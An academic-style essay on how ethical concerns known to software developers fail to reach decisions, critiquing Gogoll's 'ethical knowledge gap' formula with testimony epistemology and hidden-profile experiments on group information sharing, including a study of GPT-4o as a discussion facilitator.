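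*H_a(d)* = 1 − |*L_a(d)*| / |*V_a(d)*|

The vertical bars mean the number of items in a set, and *V_a(d)* is the set of relations visible to *a*. For uptake, he assigns a number τ between 0 and 1 to every message from one person to another, which expresses how far the listener takes it seriously. A relation belongs to *U(d)* if somebody recognizes it and tells somebody else, and τ for that message reaches a minimum θ. The ethical knowledge gap is the share of all relevant relations that never get this far:

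*G(d)* = 1 − |*U(d)*| / |*R(d)*|

In his illustration of ten relations, only one of which shapes the decision, *G* is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9.

Gogoll's definition of *U(d)* needs correcting, because under it a developer closes that part of the gap by convincing any colleague, even one with no say in the decision. He presumably means that the developer must convince whoever decides. But developers decide many small technical matters themselves. A developer who can change the timer without asking does not need to convince anyone, so once the developer recognizes the problem, credibility attenuation is no longer an obstacle.

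The denominator is harder to repair. Gogoll writes as if every decision had a definite number of ethically relevant relations, whether or not anyone notices them. Van de Poel points out that stakeholders can disagree about whether a value is relevant, how important it is, how to understand it and what it requires in a given design. His example is privacy, for which he lists three conceptions. If privacy is mainly secrecy, a system should hold little personal data and delete it after some time, and a three-day copy might be acceptable. If privacy means that people control their own information, a copy that outlasts a deletion request looks like a clear failure. The developer and the lawyer could both know every fact and still count different numbers of relations, so a researcher could not measure *G* without first taking sides.

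### What closing one mechanism would achieve

Gogoll makes his strongest claim about partial solutions, writing that "closing one while leaving the others intact produces no net improvement". If this is true, even a workshop that ended dispersal completely would be useless unless the company also dealt with recognition and credibility.

Gogoll's own numbers do not support the claim. He does not make the following calculation, but it uses only his figures. In the illustration, six relations in ten are visible, people recognize half of the visible ones, and a third of the ones they recognize shape the decision. Multiplying these rates gives 0.1, which leaves a gap of 0.9. The table shows the effect of raising one or two of the rates to 1 while the others stay the same. Fractions of a relation can be read as averages over many decisions.

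| Change | Visible | Recognized | Taken up | *G* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Dispersal ends | 10 | 5 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| Full recognition | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Full uptake | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0.70 |
| Dispersal ends, full recognition | 10 | 10 | 3.33 | 0.67 |
| Dispersal ends, full uptake | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.50 |
| Full recognition and full uptake | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0.40 |

Each change reduces the gap on its own. Ending dispersal helps least, but only because Gogoll happened to set visibility as the highest of the three rates. If only one relation in ten had been visible, ending dispersal would have multiplied the number of relations taken up by ten. Under the formula, fixing the step that fails most often helps most, and a company would have to find out which step that is.

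The claim that one repair brings no improvement is true only if another rate is zero, and roughly true if another rate is close to zero. If managers act on only one in a hundred of the ethical concerns that developers recognize, ending dispersal would raise the expected number of relations taken up from 0.03 to 0.05 out of ten, which hardly anyone would notice. Such companies may exist, but Gogoll gives no evidence of how common they are. He also describes the mechanisms as independently sufficient to sustain the gap. This is correct if it means that any one of them can keep the gap from closing completely, but it does not follow that removing one is pointless.

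Partial measures could still disappoint for two reasons. Because uptake has a threshold in his argument, making managers more willing to listen may have no effect until the improvement is large enough to carry messages over θ. He also argues that people who repeatedly speak up without effect learn to keep quiet. If a workshop encouraged developers to raise concerns and the company kept ignoring them, they might raise fewer the following year. The formula cannot represent this learning because it describes a single decision at one moment.

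The calculation also assumes that the other rates stay fixed, which there is good reason to doubt. When the lawyer tells the developer that the notice promises immediate erasure, the developer gains a context fact, which reduces dispersal. The developer may also see at once what the timer means, which is recognition. If ending dispersal raised the recognition rate from a half to three quarters, the gap would fall to 0.75 instead of 0.83. Gogoll partly concedes the point, saying that the phase of his proposal that brings the facts together serves both purposes and that the two are inseparable in practice.

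If the two mechanisms are so closely linked, his case against merely assembling people is weaker, though experiments would be needed to show by how much. One of Do-Ngoc and Carmel's interviewees, a computer scientist by background, said that meeting real users could "quickly change the direction we were going". They also found that the people most ready to question their own assumptions tended to have worked in more than one setting or had sustained contact with affected people. This suggests that recognition does come from exposure to what others know, though it may take years rather than an afternoon.

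### The translation layer and agile meetings

Gogoll proposes that organizations build a "translation layer", a regular practice that gives developers the concepts to see the ethical side of technical choices, creates settings in which colleagues trust them to speak about it, and gathers local knowledge selectively. Developers need to learn about the context, and the people who know the context need to learn about the implementation. He suggests discussions in which everyone must comment on matters outside their own field, so that a developer would be required to give an opinion about privacy, for example, and would not have to volunteer it.

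Gogoll connects this to three phases from *Introduction to Ethical Software Development*, an open-access book he wrote with Niina Zuber. In the identification phase, the organization gathers the facts and interprets them. In the deliberation phase, people discuss them in a setting that suspends the usual ranking of who may speak with authority on what. In the implementation phase, the organization turns the conclusions into technical specifications, tests and guardrails, and passes these back to the developers. For the cache, the result might be an automated test that fails whenever a deleted user's data is still readable after the permitted time. The test would keep working after everyone who attended the discussion had left the company.

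Gogoll does not say what a translation layer should look like in practice. He thinks it has to differ between organizations, and that a universal design would require the centralized knowledge that Hayek showed nobody has. This is consistent, but it makes the proposal hard to test, because he could say of any failed workshop that it had not been a translation layer.

The contrast with participation is also less sharp than Gogoll suggests. The UTOPIA laboratory would probably meet his criteria, since its designers and typographers learned each other's trade and the designers treated the typographers as authorities on page layout. His criticism applies better to a company that invites people from five departments for an afternoon and does nothing more.

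In an interview with bidt, the Bavarian research institute that ran the project behind the book, Gogoll was more practical. He said developers need time, resources and incentives to raise ethical questions, along with clearly defined roles and an open team culture. He added that organizations often already have the ethical knowledge and need to put it to use.

He also said there that AI coding assistants are changing the developer's job, so that developers write fewer individual lines and do more checking and selecting. This puts some strain on his theory, because the formal sketch assumes that the organization as a whole holds all the relevant facts. If an assistant chose the 72 hours and the reviewer approved the code without noticing, it may be that nobody in the company knows about it. A workshop can't bring out a fact that none of its participants has, so the company would have to have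 the code inspected.

Many software companies already hold regular meetings at which facts like the cache timer could come up. Agile methods such as Scrum divide the work into short cycles called sprints. Teams plan each sprint together, review the results and hold a retrospective to discuss how it went. Gogoll regards this as a partial translation layer. The flat hierarchy makes colleagues more likely to take a developer's ethical observation seriously, and the meetings give people a chance to talk.

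However, he expects a team that looks back on its caching decision to discuss it in the same terms it used when making it. He thinks more highly of Sprint 0, a preparatory phase before development. In this phase the product owner, who speaks for customers and sets priorities, can explain what matters in the field where people will use the software. But this relies on one person, who typically knows the customers well but has little knowledge of the code. The developer who knows about the cache will not bring it up at a sprint review unless they already see that it matters.

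Gogoll adds that short cycles keep the team focused on what it can ship next. He therefore wants recurring "ethical interrupts", when the team stops to return to basic questions about the product. He did not observe any agile teams, so these are predictions. They would be fairly easy to check by recording retrospectives and seeing what the teams talk about.

### Concerns that people recognize and overrule

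No published reply to Gogoll's preprint seems to have appeared yet. Do-Ngoc and Carmel do not cite him, but they address some of the same issues and give a different account. They follow a concern through four moments: perception, judgement, action, and materialisation, when it becomes part of a system or procedure. Perception is close to Gogoll's recognition, and some obstacles to action resemble his credibility problem, but his formula contains nothing like judgement or materialisation.

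People can see a concern clearly and still judge that something else matters more. One interviewee, who used dark-web intelligence to investigate exploitation, said protecting data above all else was "kind of a hindrance to the cause". Another, who also worked with law enforcement, thought using linked data to identify individuals made a system far riskier, and was willing to accept weaker investigations for the sake of human rights. Both knew the facts and had the concept of privacy, and better translation between roles would not have made them agree. Someone who worked on corporate risk software said "we still need to drive revenue first". Gogoll's *G* would be zero in a company that listened to every concern, treated each one as a reason and overruled them all for revenue.

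Other concerns got lost later. A researcher developing a tool to assess the risk of forced labour at sea wanted to spend time with the people who would use it, but the fellowship did not provide the money, contacts or mandate to do so. Another interviewee described tools that organizations dropped when the staff responsible for them left. One concern described in the interviews did affect a tool's design. A team building a screening tool for workers considered collecting photographs to tell apart workers with similar names. Frontline practitioners were in favour, but the team left the photographs out because it judged the risk of harm too high. The interviewee attributed the team's care to the "luxury of time" at a research institute.

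Do-Ngoc and Carmel are also sceptical of the idea of a gap between principles and practice. They argue that people work out what their principles mean while dealing with particular data, users and tools. On this view, Gogoll's set *R(d)* is not complete before the discussion starts, and participants in a good workshop might add to it as well as uncover parts of it.

Their evidence comes from interviews with 14 people about their own work, in a field where almost everyone shares a social purpose, and they interviewed no survivors of trafficking. Still, their view of the value of a single workshop is close to Gogoll's. They want lasting arrangements that fund sustained contact between technical staff and affected communities and give people's concerns a way to change design decisions. They warn that without such arrangements, gathering more knowledge from more people can become "participation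 washing".

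## Why a specialist's ethical observation may be discounted

The interviewees who put revenue or investigations ahead of privacy had understood the concern and decided against it. Credibility attenuation happens earlier, while listeners are deciding how much to trust the speaker. A fair-minded manager may give a developer's ethical remark too little weight, because everyone in a company must rely on others' word for most things and needs some rule for whom to believe.

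### Believing what one cannot check

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburetor needs rebuilding. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. He argues that person B can have good reason to believe a claim if B has good reason to think that person A has investigated it properly. B's reasons are about A and add nothing to the case for the claim itself. Hardwig accepts the awkward consequence that a rational person must sometimes refuse to think for himself.

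Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. The team spent about 50 person-years on equipment and perhaps another 50 collecting data, then measured 300,000 events to find 47 of the kind they wanted. Many of the 99 would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in their own article. Hardwig describes such work as a chain. D learns one fact from B and another from C, who relied on A. D contributes the knowledge that the two facts together imply a conclusion, and E hears only the conclusion.

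In a software company too, a product manager cannot normally check a developer's claim that a cache keeps deleted data for 72 hours, and the developer cannot check what the lawyer says about erasure law. The company therefore settles in advance that developers have authority on the system, product managers on users, and the legal department on the rules. Gogoll considers this division of credibility broadly rational.

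*Experts* (Goldman, 2001) helps explain why a specialist's ethical observation may be discounted. Goldman objects to Hardwig's description of a layperson's reliance on experts as blind, because listeners can often learn something about the speaker. If a stranger states a sophisticated mathematical proposition, it matters whether he is a mathematics professor or a nine-year-old. If you sit in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone describes the passing traffic, you may reasonably believe him until you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold.

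Goldman lists five kinds of evidence for choosing between experts: the arguments they give, whether other experts agree, how other experts rate them (including through formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. A job title is a weak credential, which indicates that people who understand databases have judged the developer competent with databases but isn't evidence that the developer knows privacy law. So a manager who believes the developer about the cache but prefers the lawyer's view on the regulations is using the evidence sensibly. The mistake is to rely on the title alone, because the other four kinds of evidence are easy to get in a workshop. The developer can give an argument, and a colleague can say whether the developer's previous warnings turned out to be right.

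### A claim that is half technical

Suppose the developer says that the cache keeps deleted profiles for three days, so a support agent could still read out the address of someone hiding from a violent partner. The claim contains a fact about the system, a fact about some users, and a judgment that the company should not expose them to that risk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, a listener who takes a speaker's word ascribes authority to the speaker "within the limits of presumed competence". The developer's presumed competence covers the fact about the system, so the manager may accept that fact and disregard the rest.

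This is nearly the reverse of what the manager should do. Goldman distinguishes esoteric statements, which only people with the expertise can assess, from exoteric ones, which a layperson may be able to assess. How the cache behaves is esoteric for the manager, who has to take the developer's word for it, but the manager can see without help that a leaked address can endanger somebody in hiding. A manager who discounts the ethical observation because it comes from a developer is therefore doubting the part of the claim that depends least on who makes it. But the legal question of whether three days counts as "undue delay" is esoteric for both of them, so there the manager has good reason to wait for the lawyer.

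Splitting the claim also does harm because the developer, like D in Hardwig's chain, is the person who sees what the separate facts imply together. If the manager sends the technical part to the engineering lead and the privacy part to the legal department, they may rightly confirm that the timer is set correctly and the notice is in order, but nobody would still be responsible for putting the two answers together.

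Gogoll names four forms of attenuation. He credits the list to an unnamed "research report" and gives no data on how common each form is.

- **Reframed as technical.** The insurance company answers its engineer's warning about the census data by asking for a disparate impact analysis, a statistical test of whether outcomes differ between groups.
- **Routed elsewhere.** A colleague calls the warning a compliance question and passes it to the lawyers. They do not understand the geocoding step, so they advise the team to "proceed with caution", which tells the engineers nothing about what to change.
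- **Treated as overreach.** Gogoll gives no scene for this one, but it is easy to supply. A manager tells the developer with the cache that users' expectations are the product team's business, and would the developer please stick to page speed.
- **Silenced.** The speaker expects to be ignored or punished and says nothing. The insurance engineer who was told to proceed with caution in spring might notice in autumn that a new data source tracks income, and leave it out of the conversation.

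The list is probably incomplete. In Gogoll's example, one team answers, "We just build the model", and leaves the model's use to the actuaries. That team may believe the warning but deny that it has to act on it.

Reframing and routing can also be the right response. A disparate impact analysis would show how strongly prices correlate with race, which the company needs to know, and asking for one weakens the claim only if no result would change the design. Sending the question to a lawyer is sensible if the engineer's explanation of the geocoding step goes with it. A workshop observer who heard someone say "let's ask legal" would have to follow the claim for several weeks to tell whether it had been attenuated. Silencing is even harder to observe because it leaves nothing in the minutes, so studies of organizational silence ask employees what they kept to themselves.

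### Injustice, error or sound practice

Some philosophers would call the developer's treatment an injustice. In *Testimonial Injustice*, Fricker (2007) says a speaker suffers testimonial injustice when a hearer's prejudice leads the hearer to give them too little credibility. Her main example is Tom Robinson, the black defendant in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. His lawyer proves that the attacker led with the left fist and that Robinson's left arm is disabled, but the white jury still cannot believe him. Fricker calls this injustice systematic because prejudice about social identity affects a person at work, in education and in court. She calls the injustice incidental when the prejudice operates in only one setting.

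Her book also describes hermeneutical injustice, in which a gap in a society's shared concepts puts some people at an unfair disadvantage in understanding their own experience. The usual example is Carmita Wood, who left her job at an American university in the 1970s because a professor was molesting her. She could not explain her reasons to the official handling her claim for benefits, because the term "sexual harassment" did not yet exist. Gogoll's interpretive deficit looks similar, but it disadvantages someone other than the person who has it. If a developer has no concept of indirect discrimination, the person harmed is the customer whose premium rises because of their neighbourhood. That customer has no way to work out why the premium rose, and so is closer to Wood's position.

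Kwok (2020), in *Epistemic injustice in workplace hierarchies*, argues that hierarchical workplaces contribute to both injustices and reinforce them. Kwok considers traditional hierarchy the worst form and "contestatory" hierarchy, in which workers have a right to be listened to, less unjust. In Gogoll's reading of the article, rank limits the topics on which people count as credible, so knowledge from the shop floor may stop counting as knowledge when it reaches higher ranks. The law firm's document coders fit this description well, since the senior attorney thought a chimpanzee could make their judgments. A post on the UK Labour Law Blog (2026) goes further, arguing that workers suffer both injustices from the moment they enter an employment contract.

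Those two arguments are mainly about wrongs to workers. The developer with the cache is speaking up for somebody else, and software developers have much more standing than temporary coders. This raises the question of what, if anything, is wrong when a manager discounts the developer purely because of the developer's role, with no prejudice about sex, race or class involved.

This discount can be defended as sound practice on the basis of Hardwig and Goldman. Nobody has time to assess every claim from scratch, a person's role is real evidence of what they know, and the discount applies in both directions, since the lawyer's opinions about databases get little credit either. Fricker's rule also supports it. She says that hearers must match the credibility they give a speaker to the evidence that the speaker is offering the truth, and that relying on stereotypes to do so can be entirely proper.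 A manager who doubts the developer's legal opinion because developers usually know little law has followed that rule.

The argument is good for law but much weaker for ethics. Hardwig restricts his paper to propositions for which there is evidence, and in a footnote he refers to his earlier account of moral reasoning as a dialogue among presumed equals. On that view, no job title entitles anyone to the last word on whether it is fair to leave a hidden person's address exposed for three days. An ethicist's judgment may still deserve extra weight. Goldman allows a weak sense of "expert" for someone who knows the arguments and evidence in a field thoroughly, whether or not their conclusions are right. But the people who discount the developer's moral judgment in a typical company meeting are not ethicists.

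Fricker gives an example that almost exactly parallels a discount made in error. An ethicist talks to an academic whom a web search had listed under medical sciences. When he criticizes a theory in her specialism, she gives his opinion less weight than she would give a fellow ethicist's. He is in fact a medical ethicist employed in a medical department. Fricker says that the ethicist has made an innocent mistake and done him no real testimonial injustice, and that this would be true even if her search had been hopelessly careless. A manager makes the same mistake by assuming that a developer knows nothing about the users when the developer once spent two years on the support desk. The mistake could still deprive the company of the information and do a user much greater harm.

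Two of Fricker's examples, both involving prejudice about work, also support the view that discounting a specialist's observation is an injustice. In one, referees at a scientific journal have a dogmatic prejudice against a certain research method and mark down everyone who uses it. In the other, research scientists at a large conference so disdain the few philosophers of science there that simply being one makes a person's word easy to dismiss. She counts both as testimonial injustices, though incidental ones. So people can be prejudiced, in her sense, against a professional role, and a manager who is sure that engineers don't understand people may have such a prejudice. She adds that incidental injustices can ruin a person's life if they keep recurring in work that matters deeply to them.

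Forsell (2025) argues in *Virtue and Structure in Epistemic Justice at Work* that Fricker's emphasis on the hearer is not enough for workplaces, where structures also shape whose knowledge people recognize and act on. This seems right about Gogoll's routing example, in which everyone follows the procedure and the warning still has no effect. Whether to call that outcome unjust when no one involved is prejudiced is partly a question of terminology, as Fricker says about where she draws the line around innocent error.

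The manager's response to new evidence distinguishes the three possibilities better than the size of the initial discount does. A manager can reasonably doubt a developer's first remark about privacy. A manager who still doubts after the developer has explained the reasoning and two earlier warnings have proved correct is at best careless and probably prejudiced. A workshop can easily give a merely mistaken manager the information about the developer that he or she needs, but a prejudiced manager will explain the same information away.

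When colleagues seem to discount a specialist's observation because of the specialist's role, prejudice or language may also be a cause. Holroyd and Puddifoot, in *Epistemic injustice and implicit bias*, discuss Katherine Goble, Dorothy Vaughan and Mary Jackson, Black women who worked as mathematicians and engineers at NASA and met with prejudice there in the 1960s despite their evident skill. Wilmot (2024), in *Language as a Source of Epistemic Injustice in Organisations*, argues that competence in the company's language affects how credible colleagues find a speaker. In a multinational team, colleagues might ignore a warning only because it was given in halting English. Comparing two people in the same role would help to separate these causes, and experiments on whom groups rate as competent do something similar.

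### Relying on someone and trusting their word

To remedy attenuation, Gogoll argues that companies should move from relying on developers to trusting them. He takes the distinction from the philosopher Paul Faulkner. *Testimony and Trust* (Faulkner, 2020) describes two attitudes that the everyday word "trust" covers. Someone who has forgotten their keys may trust that a colleague who always comes in early will be there to open the door. This is a prediction, and the person is disappointed if the colleague is away. Trusting the colleague *to* be there means expecting something of her, and if she lets the person down, it can feel like betrayal.

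The same difference exists in how people take each other's statements. A listener can treat a statement as evidence, like a thermometer reading, or accept the speaker's assurance, which means seeing the speaker as having taken responsibility for the listener's believing the truth. Faulkner points out that a trusting listener would feel let down on learning that a correct statement was a lucky guess. People wouldn't feel let down by a thermometer that happened to be right.

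Many workshops treat engineers' remarks as data. A facilitator collects the remarks on cards, the product team later sorts the cards for signs of risk, and nobody has to reply to the engineers. If a developer said that support agents can still see a deleted address, and the participants trusted the developer's word, someone would ask whether this was really so, the developer would say yes, they had tested it, and the group would go on from there. The developer would be answerable if the test was faulty, and the others would be answerable for what they did with the information.

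Managers have a reason to be cautious about a specialist's ethical observation. *Précis of "Knowledge on Trust"* (Faulkner, 2012) describes a problem of cooperation in which speakers want to have influence while audiences want to be informed. A developer who dislikes a feature may find ethics a convenient argument against it. Goldman's advice to look at a speaker's interests applies here, and the manager's interest in shipping the feature deserves the same scrutiny.

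Gogoll also borrows more from Faulkner than he needs. Faulkner describes trust in this fuller sense as involving no doubt or rational assessment. Such trust suits the technical part of the developer's claim, which the manager cannot assess anyway. But a manager who trusted the ethical part this way would conclude that the company is wronging its users because a developer said so. Uptake requires less, since decision makers can weigh a claim and still reject it.

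Lange and colleagues also base their account of ethics workshops on trust, but they study whether engineers trust the workshop and its facilitators. They separate reliance from trust, much as Faulkner might. Engineers will rely on a session if they find the content relevant and the facilitators competent, but to trust it they also need to feel included, able to act, and working toward shared goals. A workshop could meet all these conditions while the vice president who reads its results still regards the engineers only as people who write code.

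### What a workshop can change

When an organizer applies Gogoll's rule that everyone must comment outside their own field, the developer can comment on privacy without claiming authority on it, so it is hard to accuse the developer of overreach.

The order of speaking also matters. If the lawyer opens by describing deletion as a compliance topic, the group hears the developer's remark as a comment on the lawyer's subject. It would be better for the developer to start by describing what happens to one deleted profile hour by hour, and for the lawyer to respond with what the company has promised. Goldman argues that when a guru's followers all repeat the guru's opinion, their number adds no credibility to it. Similarly, if the head of product speaks first and five colleagues agree, the group may have learned only one person's opinion. Asking everyone to write down a view beforehand gives their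 agreement some value as evidence.

The most useful rule an organizer could introduce is probably that a named person must say, by a certain date, what happened to each concern and why. "Proceed with caution" would clearly not be an answer, since it does not say whether the timer stays. An answer such as "the notice allows for 30 days" gives the developer something to check. This rule comes close to the right to be listened to that distinguishes Kwok's contestatory hierarchy. It would also spare people some of the burden that Kwok's *Processual epistemic burdens and the struggles for recognition* describes among platform workers, who wear themselves out repeatedly assembling evidence and translating their experience for the institutions that judge it. A developer who has already explained the cache to the product, legal and security teams may well not explain it a fourth time.

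Engineers are sometimes wrong about ethics, and more often about law. A developer who demands that the company erase all of a user's data as soon as the user asks may not know that tax rules require it to keep invoices for years. Managers therefore have some reason to turn to the legal department.

But taking testimony seriously is different from deferring to it. Hardwig's layperson may raise any objection, even a devastating one, but must let the expert judge whether it is any good. The developer is the layperson on tax rules, so the lawyer can reject the demand in one sentence, and the developer should accept this. If an answer is owed, though, the lawyer must consider the demand before rejecting it. The developer is the expert on how the cache behaves, and the lawyer is the layperson. Each of them has to persuade the others about whether the remaining risk to users is acceptable.

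Requiring a reply has a drawback, because companies assign credibility by role to avoid answering everyone about everything. A company could limit the duty to concerns based on the speaker's first-hand knowledge. That would include the developer's concern about the cache but not their general views on the advertising industry. Organizers also need to avoid giving developers too much credit. Fricker describes a family doctor who is ethically burdened by the excessive faith of patients who ask him questions that call for a specialist. If a company treats its developers as its authority on ethics, managers may take their silence about a feature as approval, when the developers may not have known who would use it.

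None of these rules determines who decides after the workshop. Gogoll cites the economists Aghion and Tirole, who distinguish the formal authority an organization assigns from the real authority of people who have the relevant information. During the session, the developer has some real authority over the timer because the others cannot discuss it sensibly without the developer. Formal authority stays with the product manager, who has a target for page speed and may see the matter differently after the workshop. Gogoll would like companies to give ethical decision rights to the people who hold the specific knowledge. A facilitator cannot do that for cache timers, but senior management could do it immediately, with or without a workshop.

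## Experiments on whether groups share what only one member knows

The advice to collect everyone's view in writing before a discussion is based on the assumption that groups otherwise miss things their members know. Psychologists have tested this assumption since the 1980s with a task called a hidden profile. The experimenter divides the facts about several options among the members of a group so that each member's own facts favour a poor option. The group can find the best option only if members share facts that no one else in the group has.

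### The student body president

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students at Miami University to choose a student body president from three invented candidates. There were 16 facts about each candidate, such as his hobbies, grades and views on dormitory visiting hours. Based on other students' earlier ratings of these facts, candidate A had eight good points, four neutral ones and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good, eight neutral and four bad. A was therefore the best candidate on the facts available to the group, though Stasser and Titus say explicitly that they do not mean he was the correct choice.

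In some groups every member read everything. In the others the four members together had all the facts, but each had read all of A's bad points and only two of his eight good ones. One version of these partial descriptions made B look best to everybody. The researchers also used a version that made B look best to half the group and C to the other half, because they expected disagreement to bring out more facts. The students studied their descriptions, handed them back and talked until they agreed. The researchers had told them that the others might have read different things.

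| What members had read | Students who preferred A before the discussion | Groups that chose A |
|---|---|---|
| All the facts | 67% | 83% |
| Part of the facts, favouring B | 25% | 24% |
| Part of the facts, favouring B for half the group and C for the other half | 21% | 12% |

Seven of the 38 groups with divided facts (18 percent) chose A. If each member had mentioned the two good points he or she knew about A, everyone would have heard all eight. Each of the seven groups happened to include at least two members who had preferred A from the start, so it is doubtful that talking helped even them. The disagreement between supporters of B and C did not help either. After the discussion, students with divided facts recalled more of the winner's good points than before, although most of them had already read those points.

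### Why common knowledge comes up more often

Stasser and Titus had two explanations. People argue for the candidate they already prefer, so they mention facts in his favour. A fact that several people know also has several chances of coming up, and this effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that everyone who knows a fact mentions it with probability *p*. One such person stays silent about it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* such people all stay silent with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability that somebody mentions it is therefore

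1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each person in an eight-person meeting independently mentions a fact they know with probability *p* = 0.1, a fact that all eight know comes up about 57 percent of the time (1 − 0.9⁸). A fact that only one of them knows comes up 10 percent of the time. This difference arises even if nobody is hiding anything or favouring one side.

Under the formula, inviting more people who have never heard of the cache doesn't change the 10 percent chance that the developer mentions it. It does make the facts that everybody knows more likely to come up, and the chance of that is only 27 percent in a meeting of three. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* (Sharika, Thaikkandi and colleagues, 2024) summarizes earlier experiments with a similar pattern, in which larger groups typically talked for longer and spent more of the discussion on shared facts,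 without necessarily bringing out more of the unique ones or deciding better. Inviting a second engineer who knows about the cache would raise the chance that it comes up to 19 percent. Asking the developer directly which copies survive a deletion request would raise *p* itself, perhaps almost to 1.

The formula gives everyone the same *p* for every fact and assumes that people speak independently. In a real meeting, one remark can remind somebody of something else, or a talkative colleague can use up the time. The formula also ignores preferences and counts a fact as shared even if nobody was listening. For the cache, the most serious simplification is that *p* combines remembering a fact, seeing that it is relevant and being willing to say it. A developer who thinks of the timer as an ordinary setting may have a *p* close to zero, which would make 10 percent optimistic.

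### The pooled results

In 2012, Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden profile studies. According to Sharika and colleagues, the three found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when every member had all the information.

*Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) is a broader synthesis of 72 studies, covering 4,795 groups and about 17,000 people. It reports correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. The tendency to spend more of the discussion on shared than on unshared facts was very strong, at 0.69. Groups that brought out more unshared facts also performed better, with a correlation of 0.50, compared with 0.32 for groups that communicated more openly. This fits the results of an experiment in *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), where groups of three had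 to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about what all their members knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected how well they decided.

The correlation between information sharing and team performance was 0.51 when people rated the team's performance and 0.21 when researchers used objective measures such as profitability, although both figures come from few studies. Since an ethics workshop usually produces only ratings, its organizers could easily overestimate what the discussion achieved.

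Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch also found that teams shared more when their members resembled each other (correlation 0.22) and when more members could have found the answer alone (correlation 0.52). The teams with the most to gain from sharing therefore tended to share least. A workshop that brings together a developer, a lawyer and a support agent is this kind of team.

### What the tasks leave out

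Participants in these experiments receive facts written in plain sentences and selected because they bear on the choice. A developer, by contrast, knows thousands of details about the system and has to pick out the one that matters. The experiments also leave out tacit knowledge, because experimenters can't write it down for participants.

The experiments do not test ethical recognition either. Stasser and Titus had students rate the facts in advance to make sure readers would agree on which were good and which were bad. Anyone can see that an unpopular view counts against a candidate, but the 72-hour timer does not look like a problem on its own. An experimenter could test recognition by telling one member about the timer and another about the privacy notice, then checking whether anyone connected the two.

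Most of these tasks also have a best answer that the group could in principle prove. Nobody can prove whether three days in a cache is acceptable, and sharing is probably harder for questions like that. In the studies that Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch pooled, the bias towards shared facts was stronger when the group had to reach a judgment than when it could prove an answer (correlations of 0.86 and 0.62), though only four studies used judgment tasks.

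In another respect, the experimental task is harder than decisions in a company. The experimenter arranges the facts so that everyone starts out wrong, whereas a real team's partial knowledge may often point in the right direction. The 18 percent in the student election experiment is therefore not an estimate of how often workshops succeed.

### What helps

Telling people that others may know different things does little. The students in 1985 were told this and still failed. Paying people does not seem to be enough either. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes paid people for choosing the best option and gave each characteristic a numerical rating so that nobody could misjudge its value. The groups still found the best option less often than they would have by guessing. The researchers attributed part of the failure to memory, since people cannot share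 what they have forgotten. A developer who has worked with the cache for months is less likely to have forgotten it, but may still not think of it during a meeting about privacy.

Preparation looks more promising. *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, which summarizes a 2004 review by Wittenbaum and others, reports that people are more likely to mention facts that only they know if they were asked to recall the relevant information before the meeting. This supports collecting written responses, as some workshop facilitators do, although recalling facts privately is not quite the same as writing them down for others to read. The summary also recommends making members aware of each other's expertise. If everyone knows that one person looks after the cache, somebody may ask that person about it, and a remark about caching will not seem out of place. The organizer would have to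 announce which part of the system each engineer knows, not just list names and departments.

Having participants type instead of talk may also help. *A meta-analytic investigation of virtuality and information sharing in teams* pooled 94 studies with 5,596 groups and found that teams working through technology shared more of the information that only one member had than teams meeting face to face, but were less open with each other overall. That trade-off may be acceptable for collecting facts, but much less so for discussing whether the company has broken a promise.

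The evidence on disagreement is mixed. The 2004 review found that groups whose members disagree share more, but the student groups split between B and C did no better than the others. An organizer can introduce disagreement by appointing a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured option. In an experiment described in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups in free discussion, but they also had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. *Uncovering hidden profiles* recommends the technique only for teams already used to constructive criticism. In other teams, people might mistake the developer's objection to the cache for part of the role-play.

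Whether members know each other also matters. *Group composition and decision making*, by Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, reports on groups that had to identify the culprit in a detective task. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had all the clues. When single members held critical clues, groups in which at least two people knew each other did better, because they pooled their information while the strangers only added up their opinions. A team that works together every day therefore has an advantage over people from five departments who meet for an afternoon, but it has fewer kinds of knowledge to pool.

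### When the facts come out and the decision stays the same

Two recent experiments tested whether a facilitator can improve a group's discussion. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), 281 groups of five chose one of three invented cities to host a sporting event. The 30 facts about the cities, taken together, favoured Eldoron, but each member's own facts favoured Myloria. Some groups had no help, some saw a message urging them to share everything they knew, and others had a facilitator, either an untrained human participant or OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. Neither kind of facilitator knew anything about the cities.

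Groups helped by the language model shared about three more facts than groups without help. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61 percent of the groups with the model, against 39 percent of those without help. One likely reason is that 68 percent of the model's messages addressed a member by name, for example to point out that the group had not heard from them yet, compared with 25 percent of the human facilitators' messages. Neither the human facilitators nor the message urging people to share made a significant difference to the number of facts shared.

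But the groups did not choose better. Eldoron won in 31 percent of the groups without help, 21 percent of those that saw the message, 30 percent of those with a human facilitator and 23 percent of those with the language model. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Alsobay and colleagues calculated what each group would have chosen by adding up the good and bad points its members had mentioned. By that count, 63 percent of the groups with the language model should have chosen Eldoron. This count overstates the failure a little, because a group may reasonably care more about the weather than about tourism. Still, many groups had said enough to find the best city but chose the one they had liked from the start. Other experiments suggest that almost half of groups would miss the best option even after exchanging every relevant fact, because people judge new facts by whether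 they fit their first preference.

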